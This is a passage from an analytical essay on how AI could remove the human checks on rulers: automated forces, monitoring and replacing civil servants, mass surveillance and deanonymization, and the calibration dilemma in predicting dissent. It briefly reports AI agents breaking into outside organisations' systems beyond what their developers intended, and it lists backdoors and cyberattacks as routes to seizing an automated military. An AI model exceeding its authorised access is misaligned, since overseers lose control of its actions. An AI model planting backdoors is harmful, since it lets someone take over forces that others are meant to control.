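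Human soldiers often do fire. *How movements can succeed in the face of government repression* (NationofChange, 2017) cites figures from Chenoweth showing that governments or their forces carried out mass killings against 23 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 68 per cent of violent ones between 1955 and 2013. Smaller-scale lethal violence was still common. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reports that fewer than 34 per cent have succeeded since 2010, compared with 65 per cent in the 1990s. Chenoweth attributes this partly to governments learning to infiltrate and divide movements, but more to changes in the movements themselves. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010, and organisers came to rely more on demonstrations and less on strikes. The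 check that AI might remove was therefore already getting weaker, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

Drones, robots and AI command systems would let a ruler field the same force with fewer people. An opposition movement would then have fewer soldiers to win over, and the ruler could also be much choosier about who they are. Suppose only one soldier in ten would fire on an unarmed crowd. In a force of 15,000, that is 1,500 people, far too few if the job takes all 15,000. But if machines reduce the job to 300 operators, there are five willing soldiers for every post, so opinion in the army no longer constrains the ruler even though it hasn't changed.

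Rulers already try to use forces with few ties to the people they police, such as special guards and troops from other regions. Stephan and Chenoweth mention an argument that a movement has less leverage when language, religion or culture separates it from its opponents. In 1991, Indonesian troops in East Timor, a territory Indonesia had annexed, fired on a funeral procession and killed more than 200 people. A conscript army drawn from the whole country is much harder to use against a crowd, because some of the soldiers will have friends or relatives in it. A machine has no friends or relatives, and its operator may be hundreds of kilometres away and see the crowd only on a screen.

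Automation would also save the ruler money. In the invented example above, he had to offer the commander more than 14 when he was weakest. If the machines will clear the streets whatever happens to their commander's career, the ruler can keep most of that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a regime could store a loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with copies of it. Human loyalty needs constant renewal, because soldiers retire, have children, hear rumours and change their minds.

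In Leipzig in 1989, the forces already had an order to break up the march, and someone had to cancel it. Police machines would have carried out that order without hesitation, so the march would have been safe only if the system let a local official cancel the order. A ruler who remembered Leipzig might not allow that. A legal requirement for a person to approve each use of force would keep at least one person in place who could refuse.

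Repression would still carry risks for a ruler whose forces obeyed every order. The killings in East Timor caused outrage abroad because a British film-maker had recorded them, and the United States Congress cut off funding for Indonesian military training the following year. Violence against peaceful people can bring larger crowds, foreign sanctions and divisions among the ruler's supporters, which Stephan and Chenoweth call backfire. Using machines would remove the divisions within the units that did the killing, but people could still film it, and foreign governments might find a massacre by robots even harder to excuse. How much these reactions matter depends on whether the ruler still needs foreign trade and a working population.

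### War and policing in 2026

Armies have automated much more than police forces have. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both sides have used enormous numbers of small drones, which have caused a large share of the casualties. People have steered most of them, although in some models software takes over for the final approach to the target if jamming cuts the radio link. Ground robots have carried supplies, evacuated the wounded and sometimes attacked positions. In Gaza, Israel's army has used software to suggest targets, with officers approving the strikes. Armies still need soldiers. Both Russia and Ukraine have tried hard to find more infantry, because drones are much better at killing people than at holding ground.

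Police mostly use drones to film crowds and to view emergencies before patrol cars arrive, and robots to inspect suspected bombs. When police have used these machines as weapons, people have still been at the controls. In 2016, police in Dallas used a remote-controlled robot to deliver an explosive that killed a gunman, and in 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on protesting farmers. There is no public record of a government using weapons that select and attack its own citizens without a human decision. Rulers who wanted a massacre have still needed people to carry it out, as Iran's did in January 2026.

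Experience from war also transfers poorly to policing. It is easier to build a drone that destroys a vehicle in a field than a machine that clears a square, arrests 200 people and leaves everyone else unhurt. A ruler who doesn't care about bystanders needs much less precision, so the technology for killing a crowd is closer to ready than the technology for policing one. A desperate ruler would need the technology for killing, and threatening to use it could usually be enough.

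### Who controls the machines

An automated force still needs people to build and repair it, charge its batteries, update its software and plan its missions. These workers could refuse too, but they are further from the violence than a soldier with a rifle, and they can more easily believe that they are only fixing a motor. Their refusal would also take longer to work than a refusal by soldiers, because drones that are already charged can still fly after the mechanics walk out. Strikes by these workers would therefore matter most in long conflicts, where peaceful campaigns do worse. Foreign suppliers of chips or software could be a stronger check, at least on countries that can't make their own.

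A small technical staff can also endanger the ruler. Someone plotting an ordinary coup has to sound out many officers, any of whom might report him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists ways to take over an automated military that need far fewer people: a hidden backdoor, instructions inserted by an insider, or a cyberattack. A cyberattack is especially attractive because, unlike a bombing raid, it can give the attacker control of a working army. The culprits could be foreign enemies, staff at the companies that built the system, or politicians trying to stay in office. The research group Forethought has studied such coups in detail.

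This changes the balance between Paine's two kinds of disloyalty. An automated force is much less likely to stand aside for a popular movement, because people do that when they can imagine living under the next government. But it may be easier for someone else to seize control of it. To prevent that, the ruler could divide control among several people or buy separate systems from rival suppliers, much as rulers have long set one guard unit to watch another. Each precaution gives somebody a veto again. If three people must all approve an attack, any one of them can prevent it, so the ruler has to keep all three happy. Three people are still far fewer than an army, so automation would reduce the guardianship dilemma without ending it. It would do more to protect rulers from crowds than from their own inner circle.

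All this assumes that the machines follow orders. In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests, going beyond what their developers had intended. A system that goes too far in carrying out an order can hurt a ruler as much as one that refuses it. A human commander told to restore order by morning will usually guess what damage the ruler would not accept. An AI system may guess wrong, or follow the instruction in a way that turns the ruler's remaining supporters against him.

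Fifteen thousand machines running the same model may all fail in the same way at the same moment, because of a bug, a forged order or a situation that nobody tested. Soldiers are less likely to all fail together because they make partly separate decisions, and when one general refuses, another can take over. Rulers can't easily test how the machines would act in a revolution before one happens. They have the same problem with soldiers. Even Xu, who refused, had served for more than 38 years. But armies have had centuries to learn how soldiers behave under pressure, and nobody has that experience with AI.

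A cautious ruler would therefore keep human units alongside the machines for a long time, and those units could still refuse orders. A ruler whose army was already wavering might use an unreliable automated force because he would otherwise lose power that week.

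## Civil servants

A ruler can use obedient soldiers to clear protesters from a square, but needs officials to run a tax system or write rules on water quality. Officials can resist less openly than soldiers who refuse to fire.

### Why officials are hard to command

Shortly before Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, became US president, his predecessor, Harry Truman, predicted that Eisenhower would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen. "Poor Ike," Truman said, "it won't be a bit like the Army." The law professor Alan Rozenshtein retells this story in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), a lecture about AI and the presidency. He explains that one person can't follow what nearly three million employees in some 400 agencies are doing. Officials can stall, misread guidance or quietly resist, and often they don't know what the president wants.

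Bureaucratic autonomy is the freedom of civil servants to use their own judgement, including to delay, object or refuse. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, the political scientist Maria Nagawa (2026) argues that it exists because politicians cannot perfectly observe what their officials think or do.

Delay depends most on the minister's difficulty in telling why work is slow. An official who takes nine weeks over a file may be obstructing the minister or may just be busy. Delay rarely stops a policy, but it gives courts, legislators and journalists time to act. Expert objections work by leaving a record. If a government scientist has written that a project will poison a river, the minister has to answer the objection or risk a judge reading it later.

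Leaks alert people outside the government to abuses within it. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib among the American scandals that came to light because somebody inside the government spoke up. In all three, much of the harm had already happened, so leaks do more to get abuses punished than to stop them, although fear of a leak may deter some.

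Officials can also refuse outright, as Brecht and his colleagues did in Berlin in 1920. US law protects federal employees from punishment at work for refusing to break the law, and employees who obey an unlawful order may face prosecution under the next president.

### Reading officials' messages

Nagawa argues that AI is making it easier for politicians to see what their officials do. States are collecting more data about their own officials, and AI tools can merge and analyse records that used to be kept in separate systems. Suppose a permit officer clears ordinary applications in 20 days but takes 60 over the ones her minister favours. Suppose she also opened a confidential file the evening before a newspaper quoted it, and once complained about the minister in a work chat. No manager would have had time to put these facts together, but software could do it for every officer in the country.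 The facts don't prove that she is disloyal, though a ruler who wants to dismiss people may not need proof. Nagawa draws on cases from democracies and authoritarian regimes, and concludes that illiberal leaders can now find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal.

The most discussed example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led for President Donald Trump in 2025. Accounts of how it used AI often mix facts with plans and inferences.

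In January 2025, federal workers received an email titled "Fork in the Road" offering them deferred resignation. About 75,000 accepted. According to Rozenshtein, DOGE used Llama 2, an AI model made by Meta, to review and classify the replies. Sorting these replies is a fairly ordinary office task, not a loyalty test.

A second email, in February, asked workers for about five bullet points on what they had done the previous week. Musk announced that he would treat silence as resignation. Three sources told NBC News that the replies would go into a large language model (LLM), which would determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical", as NBC Bay Area reported in *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*. Musk denied this, writing "No LLM needed here", and described the email as a check that employees had a pulse, according to Baio in *DOGE could use AI to assess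 federal employees's responses*. Rozenshtein treats the use of AI on these replies as established, but NBC's sources described a plan.

In Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, two people say that Trump appointees warned managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that DOGE was using AI to monitor staff communications, including for language hostile to Trump or Musk. A third source had heard the same thing. Reuters could not confirm that anyone was using AI this way. The EPA denied using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE, but did not directly address whether it was using AI to watch its workers.

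In July, unnamed insiders told the Washington Post that a team under Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had sought emails and chat logs from the spy agencies to screen them with AI for opponents of Trump's agenda. The team had not yet succeeded, and Gabbard's spokesperson disputed the story, according to Marcus's *Tulsi Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails to find spies*.

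Several people in different agencies described an intention to screen for disloyalty, but none of these reports identifies an official who lost a job because software flagged a message. Rozenshtein infers loyalty screening from the known uses, reasoning that a model that can judge whether work is critical can also judge tone, loyalty or dissent. This is right about what the government could do, because it manages its own email systems, its employees have little legal privacy at work, and Meta can't withdraw a model that anyone can download. But the inference is not evidence that anyone has used a model to screen for loyalty.

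Such screening would also be limited because a model can read only what people write. It would easily spot an official who argues against an order in a memo, but would probably miss one who deliberately loses the file. Officials would also learn to word their documents to satisfy the software. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* notes that bureaucrats have incentives to manipulate the measures such systems rely on. Screening would therefore suppress honest objections more than secret obstruction, which would be bad even for the ruler.

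AI monitoring might not even need to work to affect officials, because people who think someone may be reading will write less down, whether or not the software exists. One EPA manager told staff, according to a Reuters source, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do." Rulers could punish officials for their messages before AI. Earlier in 2025, more than 100 intelligence employees lost their jobs over conversations in official chatrooms after an activist published the logs. But AI makes it possible to read every official's messages with little human labor.

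The five-bullet email itself met considerable resistance. The FBI and the Defense and State Departments told staff not to reply, and within two days the government's personnel office, OPM, was telling agencies that replies were voluntary. Many agencies later dropped the exercise or handled it internally, according to CBS News' *Trump administration officially ends "5 things" emails for federal employees*. In August, OPM's director ended it and closed the central inbox (Kupor, 2025, *Supporting Agencies Through Change*). But some of those who resisted were Trump's own appointees, including Gabbard and the FBI director, Kash Patel. Reading junior staff's messages would do little to overcome resistance from department heads protecting their own authority.

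### A model of the president

Monitoring leaves officials in place and makes resistance riskier. Replacing them with AI would remove the person who might resist.

In the United States, a legal doctrine already points in this direction. Unitary executive theory holds that the president must control all executive power, because the Constitution gives that power to "a President", in the singular. The courts have mostly fought over it by asking whom the president may fire. The Supreme Court affirmed a broad power to fire officials in 1926 and made large exceptions for independent agencies less than a decade later. In 1988, Justice Antonin Scalia was alone in defending the theory, but by 2020, Rozenshtein says, Scalia's view had become the majority's. Rozenshtein thinks these rulings mattered less than the practical problem Truman described. A president with every legal right to control three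 million people still couldn't do it. AI could make it possible, and he considers this the most dramatic of five ways in which AI could strengthen the presidency. (The others are emergency powers, automated enforcement, mass persuasion and secrecy in national security.)

In his account, developers could train a model to predict what a president would want, using the president's speeches, policy statements, executive orders and social media posts. These are public, and there are more every day. Agencies would then run every memo, agenda and recommendation through the model to check that it fitted the president's priorities.

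The next step is to have the model decide things the president has never thought about. Rozenshtein estimates that even a president who loves detail can follow only 20 or 30 major issues, and leaves the rest to officials. The model could supply a presidential "opinion" on the rest. For example, it could use the president's energy policy to answer a question about a permit to build on wetlands, and the president's agricultural priorities to answer one about labels on organic food. To keep the model accurate, staff would periodically show the president a few of its decisions and correct it where the president disagreed.

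Rozenshtein says today's tools are good enough for this, and they probably are for checking memos, but the feedback step looks weaker. Suppose the model makes a million decisions a year and the president reviews 50 of them at random. If the president agreed with all 50, the model could still be getting as many as 6 per cent wrong (the usual 95 per cent confidence limit), which is about 60,000 decisions. To bring that limit down to 0.1 per cent, the president would have to review about 3,000 decisions a year without finding a mistake.

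Public statements are also an unreliable guide to what a president wants. Presidents address them to voters, staff write many of them, and some contradict others. The president may have no view on organic labels, so the model would have to make one up, and the officials who received it couldn't tell it from a real instruction. Much of the power would go to the people who choose the training documents, write the model's instructions and pick which decisions the president sees. Agencies could become more obedient while the president knew less about what he had ordered them to do.

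Nobody has publicly documented a complete system of this kind, but the US government has used simpler tools to apply a president's policy. FedScoop reported, citing the Department of Health and Human Services' inventory, that part of the department has deployed two tools from the data company Palantir to look for job descriptions and grants that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programmes. Trump had also ordered a review of contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs to be finished within 30 days, and DOGE wrote an AI tool for it. ProPublica obtained the tool's code and instructions, and experts who examined them found serious flaws, including the use of older, general-purpose models unsuited to the work.

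The clearest case is the cancellation of grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research. According to SDNY Blog, DOGE staff gave ChatGPT brief descriptions of grants and had it generate reasons for connecting them to diversity, equity and inclusion. They also overrode the recommendations of the agency's leaders. In May 2026 a federal court found that Congress had never given DOGE authority over the grants and ordered the government to rescind the cancellations, according to LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*. The judge called the cancellations "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination", PBS News reported in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. ChatGPT did work that would normally have needed expert reviewers, who might have objected. But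 people chose the policy and wrote the prompts, and a court could still undo the result.

### Fewer refusals, fewer leaks

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents doing the work of government officials would lack motives that might lead an official to refuse an order. An agent has no career to protect, no fear of prosecution and, unless somebody designs them in, no moral or political commitments. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the government to optimise its agents for obedience, ultimately to the president. AI models do sometimes refuse requests, because their developers have trained them to, so a government that wanted no refusals would have to retrain the models or choose ones that comply.

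Whistleblowing would become rarer because the government would build its agents to keep secrets. Officials might then give the most controversial jobs to AI in order to keep them secret. But AI also leaves extensive written records. The prompts in the humanities case helped establish what DOGE had done, whereas a human reviewer could have kept the real reasons private. These records are useful only if a court, a journalist or a later government can obtain them, and a ruler who expected this could have them deleted.

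Actions would also be harder to attribute. People can usually find out whether someone at the door is a federal officer, but an AI agent working online, such as O'Keefe and colleagues' example of one that hacks a rival politician, need not reveal whom it works for. They also worry about speed, because courts often protect people by halting a government action before it does damage. If thousands of agents complete the action in an afternoon, the victims can only seek compensation, which is hard to win from the federal government.

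Elections would also matter more. A new president's orders often have little effect until they change what public servants do. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* describes the number and continuity of those servants as a source of stability. If the civil service were automated, each new president could change its behaviour at once by changing its instructions, so each side would have more to fear from losing.

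### The case for more control

Civil servants can also do harm by slowing policies down. They have interests and political opinions of their own, and the policies they delay may be good ones. Voters who elect a president to close coal plants, or to keep them open, can fairly complain if unelected officials stall for four years. *Bureaucracy Reconsidered*, in The Ideas Letter, recounts that the sociologist Max Weber thought democracy depended on a bureaucracy for rules and stability, but warned that bureaucrats could also threaten it.

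The Supreme Court has reasoned that the president should oversee the executive branch because only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation. Rozenshtein points out that, by this logic, an AI model that carried the president's wishes into millions of decisions would be the height of democratic accountability. He considers this conclusion absurd and answers that friction may be "a feature, not a bug". A more direct answer is that voters also elect Congress, which writes the laws that officials carry out, so an official who follows the statute against the president's wishes is obeying elected people too. In the humanities case, tighter presidential control took power away from Congress.

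Automation could also improve how people are treated. A clerk who can delay a permit can demand a bribe to speed it up, and may work more slowly for applicants whose religion or accent he dislikes. Software doesn't take bribes, and it can apply the same rule in every town. Whoever controls the software might still take bribes, presumably bigger ones, and a biased or mistaken system would repeat its error everywhere. Still, bureaucratic autonomy is mostly a nuisance to someone who has to bribe a clerk to register a birth. Rozenshtein himself expects AI to bring faster service and less bias, and says governments should use it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that helping a president carry out a policy agenda has real benefits, and some of them want AI to have an expansive role in administration.

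Much of the disagreement comes from treating officials' delays and their refusals to follow illegal orders as the same kind of friction. Delay obstructs lawful and unlawful policies equally, so losing some of it could be acceptable in exchange for a government that works. Refusing an illegal order obstructs no lawful policy, so losing those refusals is much harder to justify. Law-following AI, meaning agents designed to refuse illegal actions, is an attempt to keep the refusals without the delay. It would help least where the law is unclear, because in those cases an official's delay gives a court time to decide.

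### How far adoption has gone

O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally transformed the US executive branch, and the official figures are consistent with that. In April the White House budget office published an inventory of 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies in 2025, up 105 per cent from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The think tank Brookings counted 41 agencies and, using a higher total for 2024, put the increase at 69 per cent. Better reporting explains some of the growth, and more than a fifth of the official increase came from NASA, which went from about 18 uses to 425 by FedScoop's figures.

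Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that only 1,818 of the uses had reached at least the pilot stage. Many of the rest may never go into service. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that many uses streamline back-office work, though 170 at the Justice Department and 86 at the Department of Homeland Security support law enforcement. The number of tools is also a poor measure of how many people they replace. *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration*, a list by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, includes reports of agencies replacing fired workers with AI.

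Agencies classed 445 uses of AI as "high-impact", which requires them to test the systems and manage the risks. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in service lacked some of the required risk information. The definition is also narrower than it was under President Joe Biden, when the equivalent category covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. AI now has to be "the principal basis" for the outcome. Agencies have since downgraded 32 uses, including nine for law enforcement at the Justice Department. A tool that ranks people could easily fall outside the new definition if an official signs off on its list.

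In August 2026, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that AI which helps to evaluate applicants for federal jobs probably isn't "high-impact", the label that brings closer scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Light scrutiny could matter a great deal later, because a ruler who wants a compliant civil service may find it easier to select compliant people than to watch or replace existing staff. Rejected applicants also seldom learn why they were turned down.

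The inventory leaves out AI that agencies used through DOGE, including some of the uses most relevant to officials' independence. It relies on agencies' own reports, and some offices are unsure what to include.

Brookings blames the slow progress on a shortage of technical staff, difficult purchasing rules and a cautious culture. Its researchers suggest that DOGE made officials more cautious by linking AI to job cuts, since they have little reason to rush to adopt a tool that might replace them. For now, civil servants' autonomy is helping to slow the spread of AI, which could eventually end that autonomy. The job cuts may also have slowed adoption, because many of the government's AI specialists were recent hires, who are the easiest to dismiss.

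## Surveillance and automated enforcement

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff and more than 150,000 informers to watch 16 million people. Few rulers could pay for that many watchers, and any of them might keep quiet or lie. AI would let a ruler watch as many people with a much smaller staff. How much power this gives the ruler depends on how often the software is wrong and on whether the state can act on what it learns.

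### From data to action

Rozenshtein describes government AI as a pipeline of collection, analysis and execution. In surveillance, analysis involves both linking the records that belong to one person and deciding whom to flag for attention.

Phones, cameras and payment cards made data easy to collect even before modern AI, and governments gathered more than they could use. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) recalls that the US National Security Agency spent billions of dollars on mass data collection. When the agency had to justify the programme to Congress, it could show only that it had helped to catch one donation of $8,500 to a Somali terror group. London has cameras everywhere, but hardly anyone watches the recordings.

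Governments can also buy data that companies collected for other purposes. Many phone apps pass their users' locations to advertising companies, and brokers resell the data. *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026) reported from an internal document that US Customs and Border Protection had used such data to track phones, and that the immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had bought access to similar tools. A leaked list that Cushing described on the website Techdirt in July 2026 shows that ICE officials also have facial recognition apps and tools for approaching people undercover online. US police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over someone's location history, but several agencies have concluded that they can buy similar data without one. The US intelligence agencies published their first report on the commercial data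 they acquire in September 2026. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) argues that Congress should make federal law enforcement disclose its purchases too.

Bought data often has no names attached, so somebody has to link it to real people. This used to take either structured data or hours of an investigator's time. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do it from ordinary writing. The test used 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model stripped out names and links, and an agent received a summary of what remained. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of the users (67 per cent). It named 25 wrongly and mostly declined to guess at the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a government could try it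 on a million accounts for at most $4 million. The success rate would be lower for people who were hiding, since these users were not trying hard to stay anonymous.

AI also reduces the labor needed to decide whom to flag. According to Rozenshtein, FBI algorithms already assess the credibility and threat level of thousands of calls to the bureau's tip line each day, and 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's video analysis program, can do work that once took 2,000.

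Penalizing someone whom a surveillance system has flagged takes little labor if software can impose the penalty, such as a fine, a frozen bank account or a blocked travel pass. An arrest still takes several officers. AI has therefore saved the most labor earlier in the process, where staff used to link and review records. A state that automates this work may flag far more people than its police can pursue.

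### Enforcing every rule

Most countries have many more rules than they enforce. Rozenshtein points out that the United States has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, so police, prosecutors and agencies have had to choose which violations to pursue. They ignore most trivial ones and can let off somebody with a good excuse. Congress wrote harsh penalties expecting officials to save them for serious cases. If software detected every violation and opened a case automatically, the law would become much more severe without anyone changing it.

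Suppose the fine for a minor offence is $200 and the police catch one offence in a hundred. Offenders then pay an average of $2 per offence. If cameras catch every offence, the average rises to $200. To keep punishment at its old level, the legislature would have to cut the fine to $2 and make similar corrections to thousands of other laws.

Rozenshtein's main example is immigration. A president could direct a single system to find everyone who has overstayed a visa and issue an enforcement order against each one. The president might even argue that the Constitution requires this, since presidents must take care that the laws are faithfully executed and could no longer cite a shortage of staff as a reason for leaving some people alone. Carrying out the orders would still take officers, judges and places to hold people, so complete enforcement will probably come sooner for offences that a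 fine can settle.

Enforcing rules uniformly has advantages. Rozenshtein concedes that software that treated identical violations identically might satisfy constitutional guarantees of equal treatment better than officials do. Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity, so a state that caught nearly everyone could deter crime with much milder punishments. But people have often shown that a law was bad by breaking it. Gay couples lived together illegally in many countries for decades before legislatures changed the law, which they could not have done if the police had quickly caught every couple.

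A ruler may also prefer to record every violation but punish only some. If nearly every adult has broken some tax, traffic or planning rule, and the state has evidence of it, officials can wait until somebody becomes a nuisance and then prosecute. The charge would be hard to fight in court because it would be true. Other people would go unpunished only at the ruler's discretion, and only while they behaved.

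### The calibration dilemma

A ruler who fears an uprising wants to find opponents before they act, which requires prediction. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI cannot do this reliably for a whole population. A system that scores people by risk needs a threshold above which it flags them. If the threshold is low, the state punishes many innocent people, who then have a reason to oppose it, but if it is high, the state misses real opponents, who can organise undisturbed. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the calibration dilemma.

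The dilemma is severe because serious opponents are rare. The share of flags that are right depends on the test's accuracy and also on the base rate, which is how common something is in a population before any test. If p is the base rate and a is the accuracy, both for threats and for everyone else, then

share of flags that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

If ten people in a population of one million are real threats, a test that correctly classifies 99 per cent of threats and 99 per cent of everyone else will flag 9.9 of the ten on average. It will also flag about 10,000 of the other 999,990 people, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

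A stricter threshold can still flag mostly innocent people, while missing more of the real threats. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and a stricter setting flags only one innocent person in a thousand but misses half of the threats. The police then have a list of about 1,000 innocent people and five threats, so only about one flag in 200 is correct.

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI will not solve this problem: "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." They add that people learn to avoid whatever the system is built to detect, and that officials distort the data they report to their superiors.

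### Whether better AI would help

The arithmetic is right for a single test, but the police can test people again before arresting anyone. Suppose everyone who fails the first test takes a second, and everyone who fails the second takes a third. Each test is 99 per cent accurate, and the tests' errors are independent.

| Tests failed | Real threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
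|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

After three tests, the police are left with nearly all the threats and about one innocent person. So accurate prediction is possible even when threats are rare, but it then depends on whether the tests really are independent, whether people adapt, and what each check costs.

Tests based on different records are not fully independent, because some innocent people look suspicious in all of them. A journalist who interviews dissidents phones them, visits them and reads what they publish, so tests based on her calls, movements and reading will all flag her. If a tenth of the 10,000 people wrongly flagged at the start are like her, about 1,000 innocent people will be flagged by all three tests, and only one flag in a hundred will be right. Even if only 1 per cent are like her, ten out of every eleven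 flags will be wrong.

Combining bought location data, bank records and private messages may make a government's surveillance more accurate, because each source has partly different errors. Human review of the results may be a weaker check than it seems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites investigative reports that Israeli analysts spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender had proposed as a military target in Gaza, and checked only that the person was male. The Israeli army says its analysts verified that targets met legal criteria.

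More computation can also reduce errors without any new data. Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News users to LinkedIn profiles with a system strict enough that 99 per cent of its matches were right. At that level, a simple search found 4.4 per cent of the true matches, and having a model also reason about the best candidates raised the figure to 45.1 per cent. The test was easier than finding dissidents, though, because every person in it had a match.

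Requiring several tests to agree gives opponents more ways to escape, since they need to pass only one. If the ten threats learn to leave their phones at home and use coded language, and each of the three tests now catches only half of them, an average of 1.25 will fail all three. The police could lower their thresholds to compensate, but then they would flag more innocent people.

Adapting has drawbacks for the opponents too. People without phones find it harder to organise, and a phone that goes offline before every protest is itself a clue. Governments may also use AI to infiltrate the private groups that people join to avoid surveillance. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that build up a posting history over months and then join chat groups where people plan protests. Ball argues that the technology for this already exists.

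If investigating each flagged person takes ten hours, investigating 10,000 would take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for about 50 officers. An automated second test would leave 110 people to investigate, which would take one officer about seven months. At $4 a person, the price of the most expensive searches in Lermen and colleagues' study, testing all 10,000 would cost $40,000. Judging whether someone threatens the state is harder than matching two profiles, so it would probably cost more, but many governments could afford even a hundred times that price.

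Even with more checks, rulers would still not know how accurately the tests identify future rebels. Very few people have ever led a revolution, so there are few examples to learn from. If the police arrest someone as a future rebel, nobody finds out whether that person would have rebelled. A test could be 70 or 99 per cent accurate, and the company selling it has a strong incentive to claim the higher figure.

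Anastasopoulos and Lian are therefore right that any imperfect test forces a choice between two kinds of error, but wrong to suggest that better AI can't make both much rarer. They also assume that wrongly flagging people will harm the ruler. But a government that is willing to lock up a whole minority, and has little to fear from its anger, doesn't need an accurate test. In Xinjiang, a region of western China, the authorities have carried out mass detentions using a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which holds biometric, medical, location and phone data on the Uyghur minority. According to reports that Sania and colleagues cite, the system relies on simple rules, not machine learning, to determine whom to detain.

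### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The strongest statistical evidence that AI surveillance reduces protest also comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) draws on 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020. It also uses nearly three million government contracts, including 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from makers of facial recognition AI. It tracks unrest and these purchases quarterly in each prefecture, the level of government below the province.

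Police buy more AI where there has been unrest. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, its purchases of AI in the following quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. A simple comparison of unrest in places with more and less AI could therefore make AI appear to have no effect on unrest, or even to increase it, when it was reducing it.

Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather. On days when people protest somewhere in China, whether people elsewhere join in depends partly on their local weather, such as thunder and rain. The researchers used an algorithm to choose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest. They then tested whether weather that usually brings people out had less effect where the police already owned more AI.

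Weather favourable to protest raised unrest less in prefectures with more AI. In a prefecture with an average amount of AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock of AI was one standard deviation above average, the effect was 0.69, about a quarter smaller. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras without AI did not reduce it, which fits the idea that governments had enough images but too little capacity to analyse them. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer people the following year, and a larger share of those hires worked at desks, which is early evidence that a state with AI needs fewer people to keep order.

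Beraja and colleagues checked several other explanations. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not significantly reduce the effect of the weather, so the result is unlikely to reflect better-run local government in general. Neither past unrest nor local leaders' promotion prospects could explain the result.

Unlike the weather, which was effectively random, purchases of facial recognition were not random. A prefecture that bought it may also have recruited informers or put more pressure on families, and the study could check only some of these possibilities, such as police hiring. The main estimate is also imprecise. In its simplest version, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Adjusting for population makes the estimate larger but no more precise. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

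No independent replication seems to have appeared. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a critique. It points out that the China Dissent Monitor, a project that counts protests, has recorded rising dissent even as surveillance has grown. The two findings are compatible, because protests could be rising for other reasons and still be rarer than they would have been without AI. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent. But the rise suggests that any effect is too small to outweigh unpaid wages, seized land and the other grievances behind most Chinese protests.

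The study also found that in the two years after a firm won its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 49 per cent. Many of these were for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Unrest thus led the police to buy AI, and their spending helped firms develop better AI that the police could then buy.

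Gomes (2026), in *AI-tocracy dynamics*, uses a model to show that whether such a loop can continue depends on how well surveillance works. If surveillance is highly effective, a deeply autocratic state can also have rapid progress in AI. If the government can't extract useful data, harsher rule goes with declining AI technology, lower output and lower welfare. These are numerical results from a simplified model, and Gomes does not establish which case describes China. But they imply that a ruler who overestimates the accuracy of surveillance could end up poorer as well as less secure.

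### Protests under surveillance

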